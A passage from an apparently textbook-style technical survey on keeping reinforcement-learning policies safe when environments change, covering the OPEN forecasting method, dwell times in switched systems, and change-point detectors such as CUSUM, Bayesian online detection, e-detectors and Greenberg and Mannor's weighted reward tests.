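SPIN's wild bootstrap doesn't correct for this, because it randomly keeps or flips the sign of each episode's error independently. A run of twenty errors of +3 becomes a random mix of +3 and −3, so the averages of the artificial records vary much less than those of real records would. For future work, Chandak and colleagues suggest combining SPIN with time-series models that allow for correlated noise, such as ARIMA, and with versions of the wild bootstrap designed for those models. That could make the intervals reliable for average performance, but the average would still be 5 when performance in the next episode is likely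 to be 2.

### When the way of changing stays the same

The correlation that spoils the estimate of the average is useful for forecasting. In the two-regime example, the expected return in the next episode is always 0.5 plus 0.9 times the current return, even though performance jumps between regimes. This gives 7.7 after a good episode and 2.3 after a bad one.

OPEN, the forecasting method described earlier, relies on rules of this kind. Chandak and colleagues call the underlying assumption higher-order stationarity. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the MDP that actually occurs in episode $i$. For every MDP $m$ in which this expected return is $j$, and for every policy $\pi'$ that might be running in that episode, they assume

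$$\Pr\big(J_{i+1}(\pi) = j' \mid M_i = m;\, \pi'\big) = \Pr\big(J_{i+1}(\pi) = j' \mid J_i(\pi) = j;\, \pi'\big).$$

The policy's current expected return must predict its next one as well as a full description of the environment would, and the rule connecting the current return to the next must stay the same over time.

The two-regime example meets this condition. The condition fails if two regimes give the same return but have different futures. For example, a blocked infusion site that someone fixes within a day and an infection that lasts a week might both lower a policy's return to 2. Conditioning on several past returns can help, because after three days at 2 the infection is the more likely cause. Chandak and colleagues allowed for several past returns in their experiments.

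OPEN has to learn the rule from noisy estimates, and ordinary regression underestimates the slope. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, regressing each estimate on the one before gives a slope of about 0.62 instead of 0.9, even with unlimited data. This happens because the noise adds variation to the input that doesn't help predict the next return.

The remedy is an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the true input but not with its noise. OPEN uses the estimate from one episode earlier. In the example, the covariance is 7.29 between estimates two episodes apart and 8.1 between estimates one episode apart. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.9, the correct slope. The method works only if consecutive estimates are correlated, so it fails if the environment draws a new regime independently for each episode, and it is very noisy if regimes persist only slightly.

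### Change caused by the agent's own actions

Unlike SPIN and the hidden-mode model, OPEN also covers changes that the agent causes. Suppose the robot in the earlier example, which earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running, lowers all its later returns by 1% each day it runs. From day 24, a robot that always runs earns less per day than one that always walks. By day 48, its total return is also lower.

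This kind of change makes past data harder to use. If the robot has mostly been running, its motors have worn out, so the estimated returns from walking have fallen too. Regression on those estimates would predict that the returns from walking will keep falling, although they would not if the robot switched to walking.

OPEN corrects for this by using importance sampling twice. One set of weights estimates what the evaluated policy would have earned in episode $i+1$. The other adjusts for how the environment would have changed if that policy had also run in episode $i$. With the weights from the earlier two-dose example, two large doses in a row would have a combined weight of 64. To limit the noise from such large weights, OPEN scales the weights to add up to 1 and applies them to the squared errors in the regression instead of to the returns.

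In one simulation of the robot, a policy that mostly walked generated the first 2,000 episodes. A policy that ran more often then took over, and OPEN correctly predicted that this policy's performance would decline faster than its estimated past performance suggested.

Chandak and colleagues also tested OPEN on the diabetes simulator and two other tasks, with 30 trials for each setting. One was a version of the mountain-car problem in which the engine loses power depending on how fast the car has been driven. The other was dispatching air ambulances, where urgent calls rise and fall for reasons outside the dispatcher's control and each ambulance gets slower with use.

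In these tests, a method that ignored change did well in stationary environments, but its bias grew as the environment changed faster. A Fourier-based forecast captured the changes better, and OPEN was generally more accurate still. When the environment changed quickly, however, OPEN's predictions sometimes had a large total error because of their variance.

These results support OPEN for steady wear and regular oscillation. They provide less evidence about regimes that switch at random, and they measure prediction accuracy, not how often a bad policy would replace a safe one.

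OPEN cannot handle a regime that has never occurred before. Suppose the two-regime environment enters a third regime in which the candidate earns −10. No forecast made before the switch allows for such a return. After the first return of −10, the old rule predicts −8.5 for the next episode and about −0.2 for the tenth, because it assumes that returns drift back towards 5. Nothing in the data supports this recovery, and the new regime might be permanent.

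### Stable systems that become unstable when they alternate

In the examples so far, a regime switch affects only how much reward a policy collects. In a system that runs continuously, the switching itself can make the system unstable, even if it is stable in every regime.

Suppose two numbers, $p$ and $q$, measure how far a machine is from its target, so both are zero at the target. In regime A, each step turns $(p, q)$ into $(2q, 0)$. In regime B, it turns $(p, q)$ into $(0, 2p)$. Either regime alone brings the machine to its target within two steps from any starting point. The table shows what happens when the regimes alternate, starting from $(1, 0)$.

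| Step | Switching every step (B, A, B, A) | Switching every two steps (B, B, A, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 8) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (16, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the regime switches at every step, the deviation quadruples every two steps and passes a million after twenty. Each regime doubles one of the numbers and would then reset it to zero, but the switch happens first. Staying in each regime for at least two steps prevents this growth.

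Control engineers call such a minimum stay a dwell time. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues explain in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that switching between stable systems can cause instability, but that the combined system remains stable if the switches are far enough apart. Well-timed switching can also stabilize systems that are unstable on their own. Checking whether a system is stable under every possible sequence of switches is computationally very hard in general.

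Engineers often find a sufficient dwell time with a Lyapunov function, which measures the system's distance from its target and shrinks at a known rate while the regime stays the same. Each regime has its own function, so a switch can make the measured distance jump. The system has to stay in each regime long enough for the shrinking to outweigh the jump. Geromel and Colaneri's *Stabilization of Continuous-Time Switched Systems* computes a minimum dwell time from a family of such functions, without requiring the measured distance to fall at every switch.

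A safety test that evaluates each regime separately would not detect this instability. SPIN's model excludes it because every episode starts from the same distribution of states and nothing carries over from the day before. Real patients don't start each day afresh, so the assumption may be wrong for them.

### Safe switching with unknown dynamics

In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) calculate dwell times for systems whose dynamics are unknown at first. They work with linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus noise, and costs grow with the squares of the state and input. After each switch, the algorithm is told which mode comes next and decides how to control the current mode and when to leave it. In their motivating example, a doctor chooses a patient's next treatment, while the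 algorithm chooses the current dose and when to switch treatments.

Their safety condition limits the state's expected squared size at each switch. It must be at most a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of its value at the previous switch, plus a constant that depends on the noise. If the dynamics are known, a stay of $\tau$ steps is long enough when

$$\tau \ge \frac{\ln \rho + \ln \chi - \ln \bar\alpha}{-\ln(1 - \eta)}.$$

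Here $\eta$ is the guaranteed fraction by which the Lyapunov function shrinks per step, apart from noise. $\rho$ and $\chi$ describe how unevenly the Lyapunov functions of the current and next modes weight different directions, and so how much of this shrinkage a switch can undo. With $\rho = \chi = 4$ and $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, the minimum stay is 5 steps if the function halves at every step, but 16 if it shrinks by 20% per step.

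When the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from data and computes the dwell time from a confidence set around the estimates. Until it has enough data on a mode, it uses a fallback controller already known to stabilize that mode. Chekan and colleagues prove that the resulting dwell times satisfy the safety condition with high probability.

They also limit the extra cost compared with an algorithm that knows the dynamics from the start. Ignoring logarithms, this extra cost grows at most as

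$$|\mathcal{M}|^{1/4}\, n_s^{3/4} + n_m,$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of modes and $n_s$ the number of switches. The last term, $n_m$, counts "malignant" switches, those into a mode that is more costly from at least some states. The first term grows more slowly than the number of switches, so its share per switch shrinks towards zero.

The second term matters more when modes recur. If two modes with different costs alternate, switching in at least one direction is malignant, so at least half of all switches are malignant. The bound then grows at least in proportion to the number of switches, so it no longer shows that the extra cost per switch disappears.

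The safety result also depends on control over when switches happen. A doctor can delay changing a drug but can't control the timing of an infection. When switches come from the environment, a minimum dwell time is only an assumption. In the two-regime example, where the average stay is 20 episodes, 19% of stays last fewer than five.

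## Detection delay and false alarms

An operator who can't forecast or prevent a sudden change can still try to notice it quickly and return to the safe policy. But faster detection means more false alarms, because a detector that reacts quickly to real changes also reacts to bad luck. The theory of this trade-off, which grew out of industrial quality control, gives the shortest delay any detector can achieve when episodes are independent and their distributions are known.

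### Why a repeated test always gives a false alarm in the end

Suppose an operator tests after every episode whether the latest returns still fit the policy's past performance, and raises an alarm when p < 0.05. Each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and these risks accumulate, as with repeated policy updates. If the tests use independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after 14 episodes and over 99% after 100. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that someone who checks a model this way every day will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year.

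If a detector tests for a change after every episode at a fixed significance threshold, it will eventually raise a false alarm. Testing all the data collected so far delays the false alarm, because consecutive tests share most of their data, but does not prevent it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of pure noise eventually strays more than any fixed number of standard errors from its true mean. A stricter threshold also only delays the false alarm. With a threshold of p < 0.001 and only new data in each test, the first one comes after 1,000 episodes on average.

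Statisticians measure how often a detector raises false alarms by its average run length, the expected number of episodes until the first alarm if nothing ever changes. The false alarm rate is one divided by this number. A detector with an average run length of 1,000 can still raise a false alarm much earlier. If each episode has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 10% chance of at least one in the first 100 episodes and a 63% chance in the first 1,000.

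The detection delay here is the number of episodes from the change point to the alarm, including the episode that triggers it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that for a given average run length, no detector has the smallest average delay for every possible change point. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging detectors by their worst-case average delay over all change points and all possible returns before the change.

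### CUSUM

The oldest control charts, introduced by Walter Shewhart, use only the latest measurement. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed accumulating evidence over time, a method now called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). It measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a return after the change divided by its probability before the change.

Take the earlier candidate whose performance drops from 8 to 3, with normally distributed returns and a standard deviation of 2. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a return $x$ is

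$$\frac{(x-8)^2 - (x-3)^2}{2 \times 2^2} = \frac{55 - 10x}{8} = 1.25\,(5.5 - x).$$

A return below 5.5, the midpoint between the two means, is evidence of the drop, and a return above it is evidence against. CUSUM adds up these increments but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\big(0,\; W_{n-1} + 1.25\,(5.5 - x_n)\big)$$

The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold, here $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. In the table, the drop takes effect in episode 5, and each return after it equals the new mean.

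| Episode | Return | Increment | $W_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −1.88 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | +0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 8 | −3.13 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | +3.13 | 3.13 |
| 6 | 3 | +3.13 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 3 | +3.13 | 9.38 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the third episode after the change. In the earlier example, the candidate was still passing a safety test with a constant level 39 episodes after the same drop, and it was still passing a test with a linear trend 6 episodes after the drop.

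Without the floor at zero, a hundred returns of 8 would bring the total to about −312, and it would then take 103 returns of 3 to reach the threshold.

The threshold of $\ln 1000$ ensures an average run length of at least 1,000 episodes. If nothing has changed, the product of the likelihood ratios from any fixed starting episode up to the present averages 1. After $n$ episodes there are $n$ possible starts, so the sum of these products averages $n$. The Shiryaev–Roberts detector, which waits for this sum to reach 1,000, therefore runs for at least 1,000 episodes on average. CUSUM uses only the largest product, which can't reach 1,000 before the sum does, so the same bound holds. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives the proof for Shiryaev–Roberts.

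CUSUM requires the user to specify the means before and after the change. If the candidate's performance drops to 7 instead of 3, the average increment is 1.25 × (5.5 − 7) = −1.9, so the total keeps falling back to zero and only an unlucky run of low returns will trigger an alarm. Missing this change is harmless because a candidate that earns 7 is still better than the safe policy, which earns 5. A drop to 4.9 makes the candidate worse than the safe policy. The average increment is then 0.75, and the total takes about nine episodes to reach the threshold.

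When the size of the drop is unknown, the detector can use whichever new mean fits the recent data best, or average the likelihood ratio over many possible means. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that both approaches have nearly the same delay as CUSUM with the correct mean, if false alarms are rare enough. Both approaches need more memory and computation because they have no simple update like the one above.

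### The shortest possible delay

After the change, $W_n$ rises on average by the mean of the log-likelihood ratio under the new distribution. This mean is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, and measures how easy it is to tell the two distributions apart. To reach a threshold of $\ln \gamma$, the total needs roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

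where $\gamma$ is the average run length. The second formula is for normal returns with standard deviation $\sigma$ whose mean drops by $\Delta$.

Lorden proved that, as $\gamma$ grows, no detector can have a worst-case average delay meaningfully below this. George Moustakides later proved that, for every $\gamma$, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of any detector when its threshold is set to give exactly the required run length. Both results assume independent returns and known distributions. With $\sigma = 2$ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the formula gives a delay of about 55 episodes for a drop of 1 and about 2 for a drop of 5.

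Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay. By the formula, raising the average run length from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 18 episodes to the delay for a drop of 1. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) calculated CUSUM's delays numerically in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* and found the same increase, but their delays are shorter than the formula's, rising from 31 to 49 episodes. One reason is that the threshold $\ln \gamma$ is higher than necessary, since a threshold of 4.3 already gives an average run length of 1,000 for this drop.

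### Return lost before the alarm

Until the alarm, each episode loses $\Delta$ compared with the old performance. Multiplying this by the delay gives the total loss:

$$\Delta \times \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln\gamma}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln \gamma}{\Delta} \approx \frac{55}{\Delta}$$

The total loss before the alarm is inversely proportional to the size of the drop. It is about 55 for a drop of 1 and about 11 for a drop of 5.

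Under this rule, a small jump can do more damage than a large one, because the operator can easily distinguish a large jump from noise and end it soon, while a small one keeps reducing return a little in every episode. But the rule fails for very small drops. The table compares it with the numerical results of Moustakides and colleagues, converted to a standard deviation of 2.

| Drop | Delay by the formula | Loss by the formula | Calculated delay | Calculated loss |
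|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 138,000 | 2,760 | 819 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 1,382 | 276 | 243 | 49 |
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 | 10 | 21 |

For a drop of 0.02, the alarm comes after 819 episodes on average, compared with 1,000 for a false alarm when there is no drop. The detector barely responds to a drop this small, and most of these alarms would have occurred without it. Lorden's limit assumes that the change stays the same size as $\gamma$ grows. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) examines the case where an adversary makes the change smaller as false alarms become rarer.

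The rule also fails for very large drops, because detection takes at least one episode. With a drop of 100, the agent loses at least 100 before any alarm, about twice the largest calculated loss in the table. So the loss is greatest for small but noticeable drops and for enormous ones, and lowest in between.

The return lost since the drop is also a poor measure of whether the safety guarantee is broken. If the safe policy earns 5, a candidate whose return drops from 5.5 to 4.5 is worse than the safe policy for an average of 31 episodes before the alarm, while one that drops from 8 to 3 is worse for only about two. A candidate that drops from 8 to 7 loses as much return as the first but never breaks the guarantee.

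### When one bad episode is irreversible

Adding up losses makes sense only if the operator can recover from each one. If a single bad episode can kill a patient or destroy a robot, a short average delay offers little protection, because even the best detector can raise an alarm no earlier than the first return after the change.

Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, proved that for a given average run length, Shewhart's chart has the highest chance of catching a change in the first episode after it. The chart ignores all earlier returns. For an average run length of 1,000, its threshold is set so that a normal return falls below it once in 1,000 episodes. In the 8-to-3 example, that threshold is 1.8. After the drop, a return falls below 1.8 only 28% of the time, so even the best rule misses the first bad episode almost three times out of four. The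 drop would have to be at least 6.2 standard deviations, or 12.4 points, for the chart to catch it in the first episode 99.9% of the time.

Some harms can still be avoided if the alarm comes within a few episodes of the change. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, count an alarm as a success if it comes within a fixed number of episodes after the change, and as a miss if later. The best rule for an average version of this criterion combines the evidence for every possible change time within that window. If the window is long compared with $\ln\gamma / D$, a simple fixed threshold does almost as well in the worst case. If the window is much shorter, no rule can reliably detect the change in time while keeping false alarms very rare, because Lorden's limit applies here too.

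A detector that monitors returns can prevent a second disaster but not the first. Even a perfect one would raise an alarm only after the first bad episode, because the operator learns the return only when the episode is over.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM gives a yes-or-no alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for every possible time since the last change. After each episode, this time either grows by one or resets to zero. The probability of a reset is called the hazard, and a constant hazard of 1/100 means a change every 100 episodes on average.

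Suppose returns have been around 8 for so long that the mean is certain. The hazard is 1/100, and the operator expects the mean after a change to be around 5, with a standard deviation of 5. Then a return of 3 arrives. Its probability density is 0.0088 if nothing has changed and 0.069 if the mean has just changed, so the probability of a change is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.069}{0.01 \times 0.069 + 0.99 \times 0.0088} \approx 7\%.$$

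A second return of 3 raises this to 58%, and a third to 96%. Unlike basic CUSUM, the method does not require the new mean in advance, because it estimates that mean from the returns since each possible change point.

If the model is correct, an operator who acts only when the probability of a change exceeds 95% will be wrong in at most 5% of alarms. This bound is easier to interpret than an average run length, but it depends on correct values for the hazard, the noise and the expected range of new means. The method also assumes that returns between two changes are independent and identically distributed, and that once the time of the last change is known, data from before it do not help to predict the next return. The second assumption is wasteful when regimes recur, because the method has to relearn the good regime's mean each time that regime comes back.

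### E-detectors

CUSUM and the Bayesian method both require a model of the noise. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method that can work without one. It is based on an imaginary gambler who bets that performance has dropped. If it hasn't, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most 1 on average, no matter when they stop. A large gain is therefore evidence that performance has dropped.

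Suppose returns always lie between 0 and 1, and the old performance was at least 0.5. With a suitable bet, a return of $X_n$ multiplies the gambler's money by

$$L_n = 1 + (0.5 - X_n).$$

A return of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a return of 0.9 by 0.6. Since nobody knows when a change will come, a new gambler starts with 1 unit before every episode. Their total wealth is

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1).$$

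The alarm sounds when $M_n$ reaches 1,000. If every return after a change is 0.1, this takes at most 17 episodes. A different bet size might trigger the alarm sooner, and Shin and colleagues show how to combine many sizes so that the user doesn't have to choose one.

The average run length is at least 1,000, for the same reason as with Shiryaev–Roberts. The gamblers bring one unit per episode, and if performance hasn't dropped, their total wealth is on average no more than what they brought. They therefore need at least 1,000 episodes on average to reach 1,000 units. The proof holds for any distribution of returns between 0 and 1, even one that keeps changing. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) adds, for a detector of the same type, that the chance of a false alarm in the first $m$ episodes is at most $m/1000$.

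Shin and colleagues applied a version of this to the score differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no game's difference exceeds 80 points. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons. The alarm sounded in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

A monitor can also give a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance that it *ever* raises a false alarm. Farran's monitor does this by starting each later gambler with less money. At a limit of 5%, a gambler who starts in the first episode has to multiply their stake by 40 to trigger the alarm alone, while one who starts in episode 1,000 has to multiply it by about 20 million. Shin and colleagues point out that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. A system that has run well for years would therefore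 react to a change more slowly than a new one.

### How dependence breaks the promise

E-detectors require each bet to be fair or unfavorable given everything that has happened so far, but the returns don't have to be independent. In the example, the expected return of the next episode must be at least 0.5 after every possible history, not just on average over the long run.

The earlier environment with two regimes shows the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, its candidate earns 0.8 in the good regime, 0.2 in the bad one and 0.5 on average. But during a bad stretch the next return is very likely to be 0.2 again, and the gamblers' money grows by 30% per episode. About 20 bad episodes in a row are enough for an alarm, and more than a third of bad stretches last that long. The first alarm comes in under 100 episodes on average, instead of the promised 1,000 or more, although the environment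 is switching exactly as it always has. (An operator who wants to know about bad stretches might welcome this alarm. It is false only as evidence that something new has happened.)

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how often such monitors go off, using three pretrained forecasting models on five real data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use. A small add-on program corrected the forecasts as new data came in, and a monitor checked the program's errors for signs of change. The monitor ranked each new error among recent ones and bet that the ranks would not be evenly spread. The bet is fair if the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely.

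The monitor limited the chance of a false alarm to 5%, so Han and Qu would have expected alarms in at most about 7 of their 135 runs if the data had been exchangeable. The monitor raised an alarm in all 135. On artificial data that were exchangeable, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

Han and Qu then fed the same ranks to e-detectors, which also raised an alarm in all 135 runs at each of three thresholds (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000). The result at 1,000 means little, because the streams were 13,000 to 52,000 steps long and an average run length of 1,000 allows many false alarms. At 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run, when they expected between 1.3 and 5.2. At 100,000, every run raised an alarm, although the chance of any alarm should have been at most about 52% even on the longest stream.

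These results do not contradict the theorem, because its premise was false. The errors were dependent partly because each forecast covered the next 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, and one odd value could affect 96 errors in a row. The data themselves may also have changed, since Han and Qu call a stream "clean" if they had not corrupted it and do not claim that it was stationary. The 135 runs are weaker evidence than runs on 135 separate streams would be, because they all reuse the same five streams.

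Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial streams made of a smooth, fixed pattern plus independent noise, so no real change could occur. The monitor still raised an alarm in all 60 runs, within the first 67 steps of testing. The add-on program kept adjusting itself, which affected the errors that the monitor tracked. A reinforcement learning system that updates its policy while a detector monitors the returns has a similar loop, so this result is more worrying for safety guarantees than the one on real data.

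The alarms also increased the program's errors. Each one made the program adapt more aggressively, and during one disturbance in the weather data this left the error 12 times as large as without the monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the program's errors grew out of control on clean data in all six runs.

CUSUM can handle dependence if the user can model it. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version, with a similar limit on its delay, that compares how probable each return is with and without a change, given all the earlier returns. In the two-regime environment, this detector would treat a run of twenty bad episodes as normal but would react if bad stretches became much longer. However, the user has to know how the environment usually switches, and e-detectors were supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

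### Missed switches and collisions

Whether faster detection prevents harm depends on what happens after the alarm. Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, using two simulated robot arms that shared a workspace. They aim to make collaboration safe with people as well as other robots, but the experiments involved no humans. One arm picked up and placed objects. The other followed one of four scripts, such as helping or getting in the way, and switched to another partway through the episode.

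After the switch, the arms collided an average of 2.34 times per episode without a detector and 1.11 times with one, a reduction of 52%. Coming within 10 centimeters of each other counted as a collision.

Detection speed mattered much less. The best detector without extra information caught 86% of switches within three steps, or 150 milliseconds. Bayesian online detection caught 58%, and the slowest method caught 30%. Yet their collision counts were 1.01, 1.06 and 1.20, and these differences are well within the variation between runs. A detector that was told the exact moment of the switch had a count of 1.07.

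In longer episodes, having a detector no longer helped. The robot had 2.4 collisions after the switch without a detector, compared with 2.6 for the idealized detector and about 3.5 each for two of the learned ones. Naik and colleagues found that the robot with the idealized detector changed its strategy so abruptly at the switch that it briefly moved too close to its partner.

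## Detecting a break in a policy's returns

The detectors in the previous section work best on independent measurements with equal, known noise, and a policy's returns rarely meet these conditions. Rewards within an episode are correlated, and some are far noisier than others. Performance estimates from importance sampling contain rare but very large values. Policy updates can also make the returns jump when the environment hasn't changed.

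### Why returns are a difficult series

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the rewards of trained agents in simulators. In HalfCheetah, where a two-dimensional cheetah runs as fast as possible for 1,000 steps, rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. In Pendulum, where the agent keeps a pole upright, the reward's variance was up to 100,000 times as large at some steps as at others. A detector that uses only each episode's total reward avoids counting correlated rewards as independent evidence, but the noisiest steps then obscure changes in the rest, so they need less weight.

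Importance sampling can make a break slow to detect. In the earlier two-dose example, the new policy's estimate for any day before the change is either 0.22 or 16. Suppose the return of a large dose falls from 2 to 0, which lowers the new policy's performance from 1.8 to 0.2. By the delay formula in the previous section, a detector that follows the average of these estimates needs roughly 120 days to detect the change, though this figure is only approximate because the formula assumes normal noise. An operator who runs the new policy directly gets a return of 0, which never occurred before the change, on four days out of five.

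Monitoring the returns of the running policy is therefore better, because they need no weights. If weights are unavoidable, clipping them limits the noise. Clipping also biases the estimates, but this does little harm in a detector if the reference data have the same bias.

Policy updates also cause breaks in returns. When the new policy replaces the old one in that example, average returns jump from 1.1 to 1.8 although the patient is the same. The simplest remedy is to monitor a frozen policy, one that has stopped learning, and collect new reference data after each update. If the system has to keep learning, the operator can run a frozen policy in every tenth episode and monitor only those episodes, but a break that would have taken three episodes to detect then takes thirty.

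*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors on teams of agents that were still learning. The fastest detector raised roughly 300 alarms before and after the real change, so its speed was of little use. Other settings produced fewer alarms but longer delays.

### Weighting each reward by its noise

Greenberg and Mannor start with a reference set of episodes, recorded while the frozen policy was working properly. From these they estimate the average reward at each step and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of every step's variance and every pair of steps' covariance. They then monitor a weighted sum of the rewards $X_t$:

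$$s = \sum_t w_t X_t, \qquad w = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so each step's weight is the sum of its column in the inverse matrix. If the rewards are independent, each step's weight is one divided by that step's variance. The test signals a decline when $s$ falls below a threshold. It requires no model of the environment or knowledge of the policy.

Suppose an episode has two steps with independent rewards. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 10, so the variances are 1 and 100. A fault then lowers both rewards by 1.

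| | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.01 |
| Drop caused by the fault | 2 | 1.01 |
| Standard deviation per episode | 10.05 | 1.005 |
| Drop in standard deviations | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Episodes needed | 217 | 9 |

The last row is for a single test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching the fault. The plain sum needs about 25 times as many episodes because the second reward adds a lot of noise and little information. The first reward of one episode is about as informative as the plain sums of 26 episodes.

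If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the weights become 2.56 and −0.19, and the weighted sum needs only 4 episodes. The second weight is negative because the two rewards tend to be unusually high or low together, so subtracting some of the second removes noise from the first.

Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same false alarm rate detects a drop more often than the weighted sum does. This holds when the rewards are jointly normal with known means and covariances, and the drop is equal at every step and leaves the covariances unchanged. Without normality, the weighted sum still does at least as well as the plain sum in the long run if the drop is equal at every step. Its advantage grows as the noise becomes more uneven.

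Real faults often affect only part of an episode. For these, Greenberg and Mannor propose a second test, which weights each step's deviation from its usual value as the first test does, but adds up only the lowest weighted deviations (the lowest 90% in the experiments). This test is nearly optimal for small drops that affect that share of the steps.

### Resampling whole episodes to control false alarms

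The threshold has to allow for repeated testing. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor tested 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, each time over both a short and a long stretch of recent data, for a total of 4,000 tests in a run. Dividing a 5% risk of a false alarm equally among them would require a p-value below 0.0000125, which is much too strict because consecutive tests share most of their data.

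Their bootstrap instead draws whole episodes at random from the reference set, with replacement, and joins them into an artificial record in which nothing has changed. It runs all the tests on this record and keeps the smallest p-value. After many repetitions, it sets the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial records would have raised an alarm. Drawing whole episodes rather than single rewards preserves the correlations within each episode.

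If false alarms come at a constant rate, a 5% risk of one per 50 episodes corresponds to about one every 975 episodes, close to the average run length of 1,000 in the earlier examples.

In a summary of the work, Greenberg names two main assumptions, that the episodes are independent and identically distributed and that a set of valid reference episodes exists. The first assumption fails in the earlier environment with two regimes, where bad episodes come in runs of about twenty. Drawing episodes at random breaks up these runs, so the threshold would be too easy to cross and an ordinary bad stretch could set off the alarm. A natural fix would be to draw blocks of consecutive episodes, each much longer than a typical regime.

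The second assumption can be hard to meet. Greenberg and Mannor used between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes, although 300 were enough for reliable thresholds in HalfCheetah. They first averaged the rewards over intervals of 25 steps, which reduced the number of variances and covariances to estimate from about 500,000 to 820. For a patient with day-long episodes, collecting even 300 would take ten months, and the environment would have to stay essentially the same throughout.

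### Results in Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Greenberg and Mannor trained an agent in each of three simulators and then froze it. In the third simulator, Humanoid, a simulated person must walk without falling. They changed each environment in several ways, such as raising the penalty for using force (the "control cost") or changing gravity or the length of a limb. They ran each scenario 100 times, and each run began with episodes in the unchanged environment.

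When nothing changed, the false alarm rates were close to the intended 5% in all three simulators. With 100 runs, each rate is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. The bootstrap also set the thresholds for the standard tests, so the comparison between methods is fair in this respect.

The new tests detected every increase in control cost, usually within a few episodes. The standard tests did much worse. A test of the plain mean missed the change in Pendulum even when the control cost rose to 300% of its original value. In HalfCheetah, the standard tests sometimes detected more changes from the first 100 steps of an episode than from ten whole episodes, for the same reason as in the two-step example.

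These results are good evidence for the weights, but failing to detect a higher control cost doesn't necessarily break a safety guarantee. The control cost is usually the smaller part of the reward, so even tripling it may lower the return only slightly. The CUSUM in the comparison also added up individual rewards as if they were independent. It would probably have worked better on the weighted sum of each episode.

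Checking both a short and a long window of recent episodes proved useful. In HalfCheetah, the last 5 episodes were enough to detect a 30% rise in control cost, but detecting a 10% rise required the last 50.

The test designed for a uniform drop fails when the rewards at its most heavily weighted steps rise while the others fall. This happened in Pendulum when the researchers lengthened the pole. In the two-step example with independent rewards, suppose the first reward rises by 1 and the second falls by 50. The return falls by 49, but the weighted sum changes by 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the test indicates a slight improvement. The version that leaves out some steps worked under increased gravity in HalfCheetah but not with the extreme weights in Pendulum.

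The opposite error also occurred when the pole was shorter. The new tests raised alarms although the average reward had risen. Greenberg and Mannor see this as an advantage because the alarms reveal a change before it does damage, but for a guarantee about returns they are false alarms.

Their solution is to run the new test alongside the plain mean and a standard test for changes in several variables at once, with one threshold for all of them. In every scenario, this mixed test did nearly as well as the best of its component tests. It is the sensible choice for a safety guarantee, which concerns the return itself rather than the weighted sum.

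### Later work on missing and slow rewards

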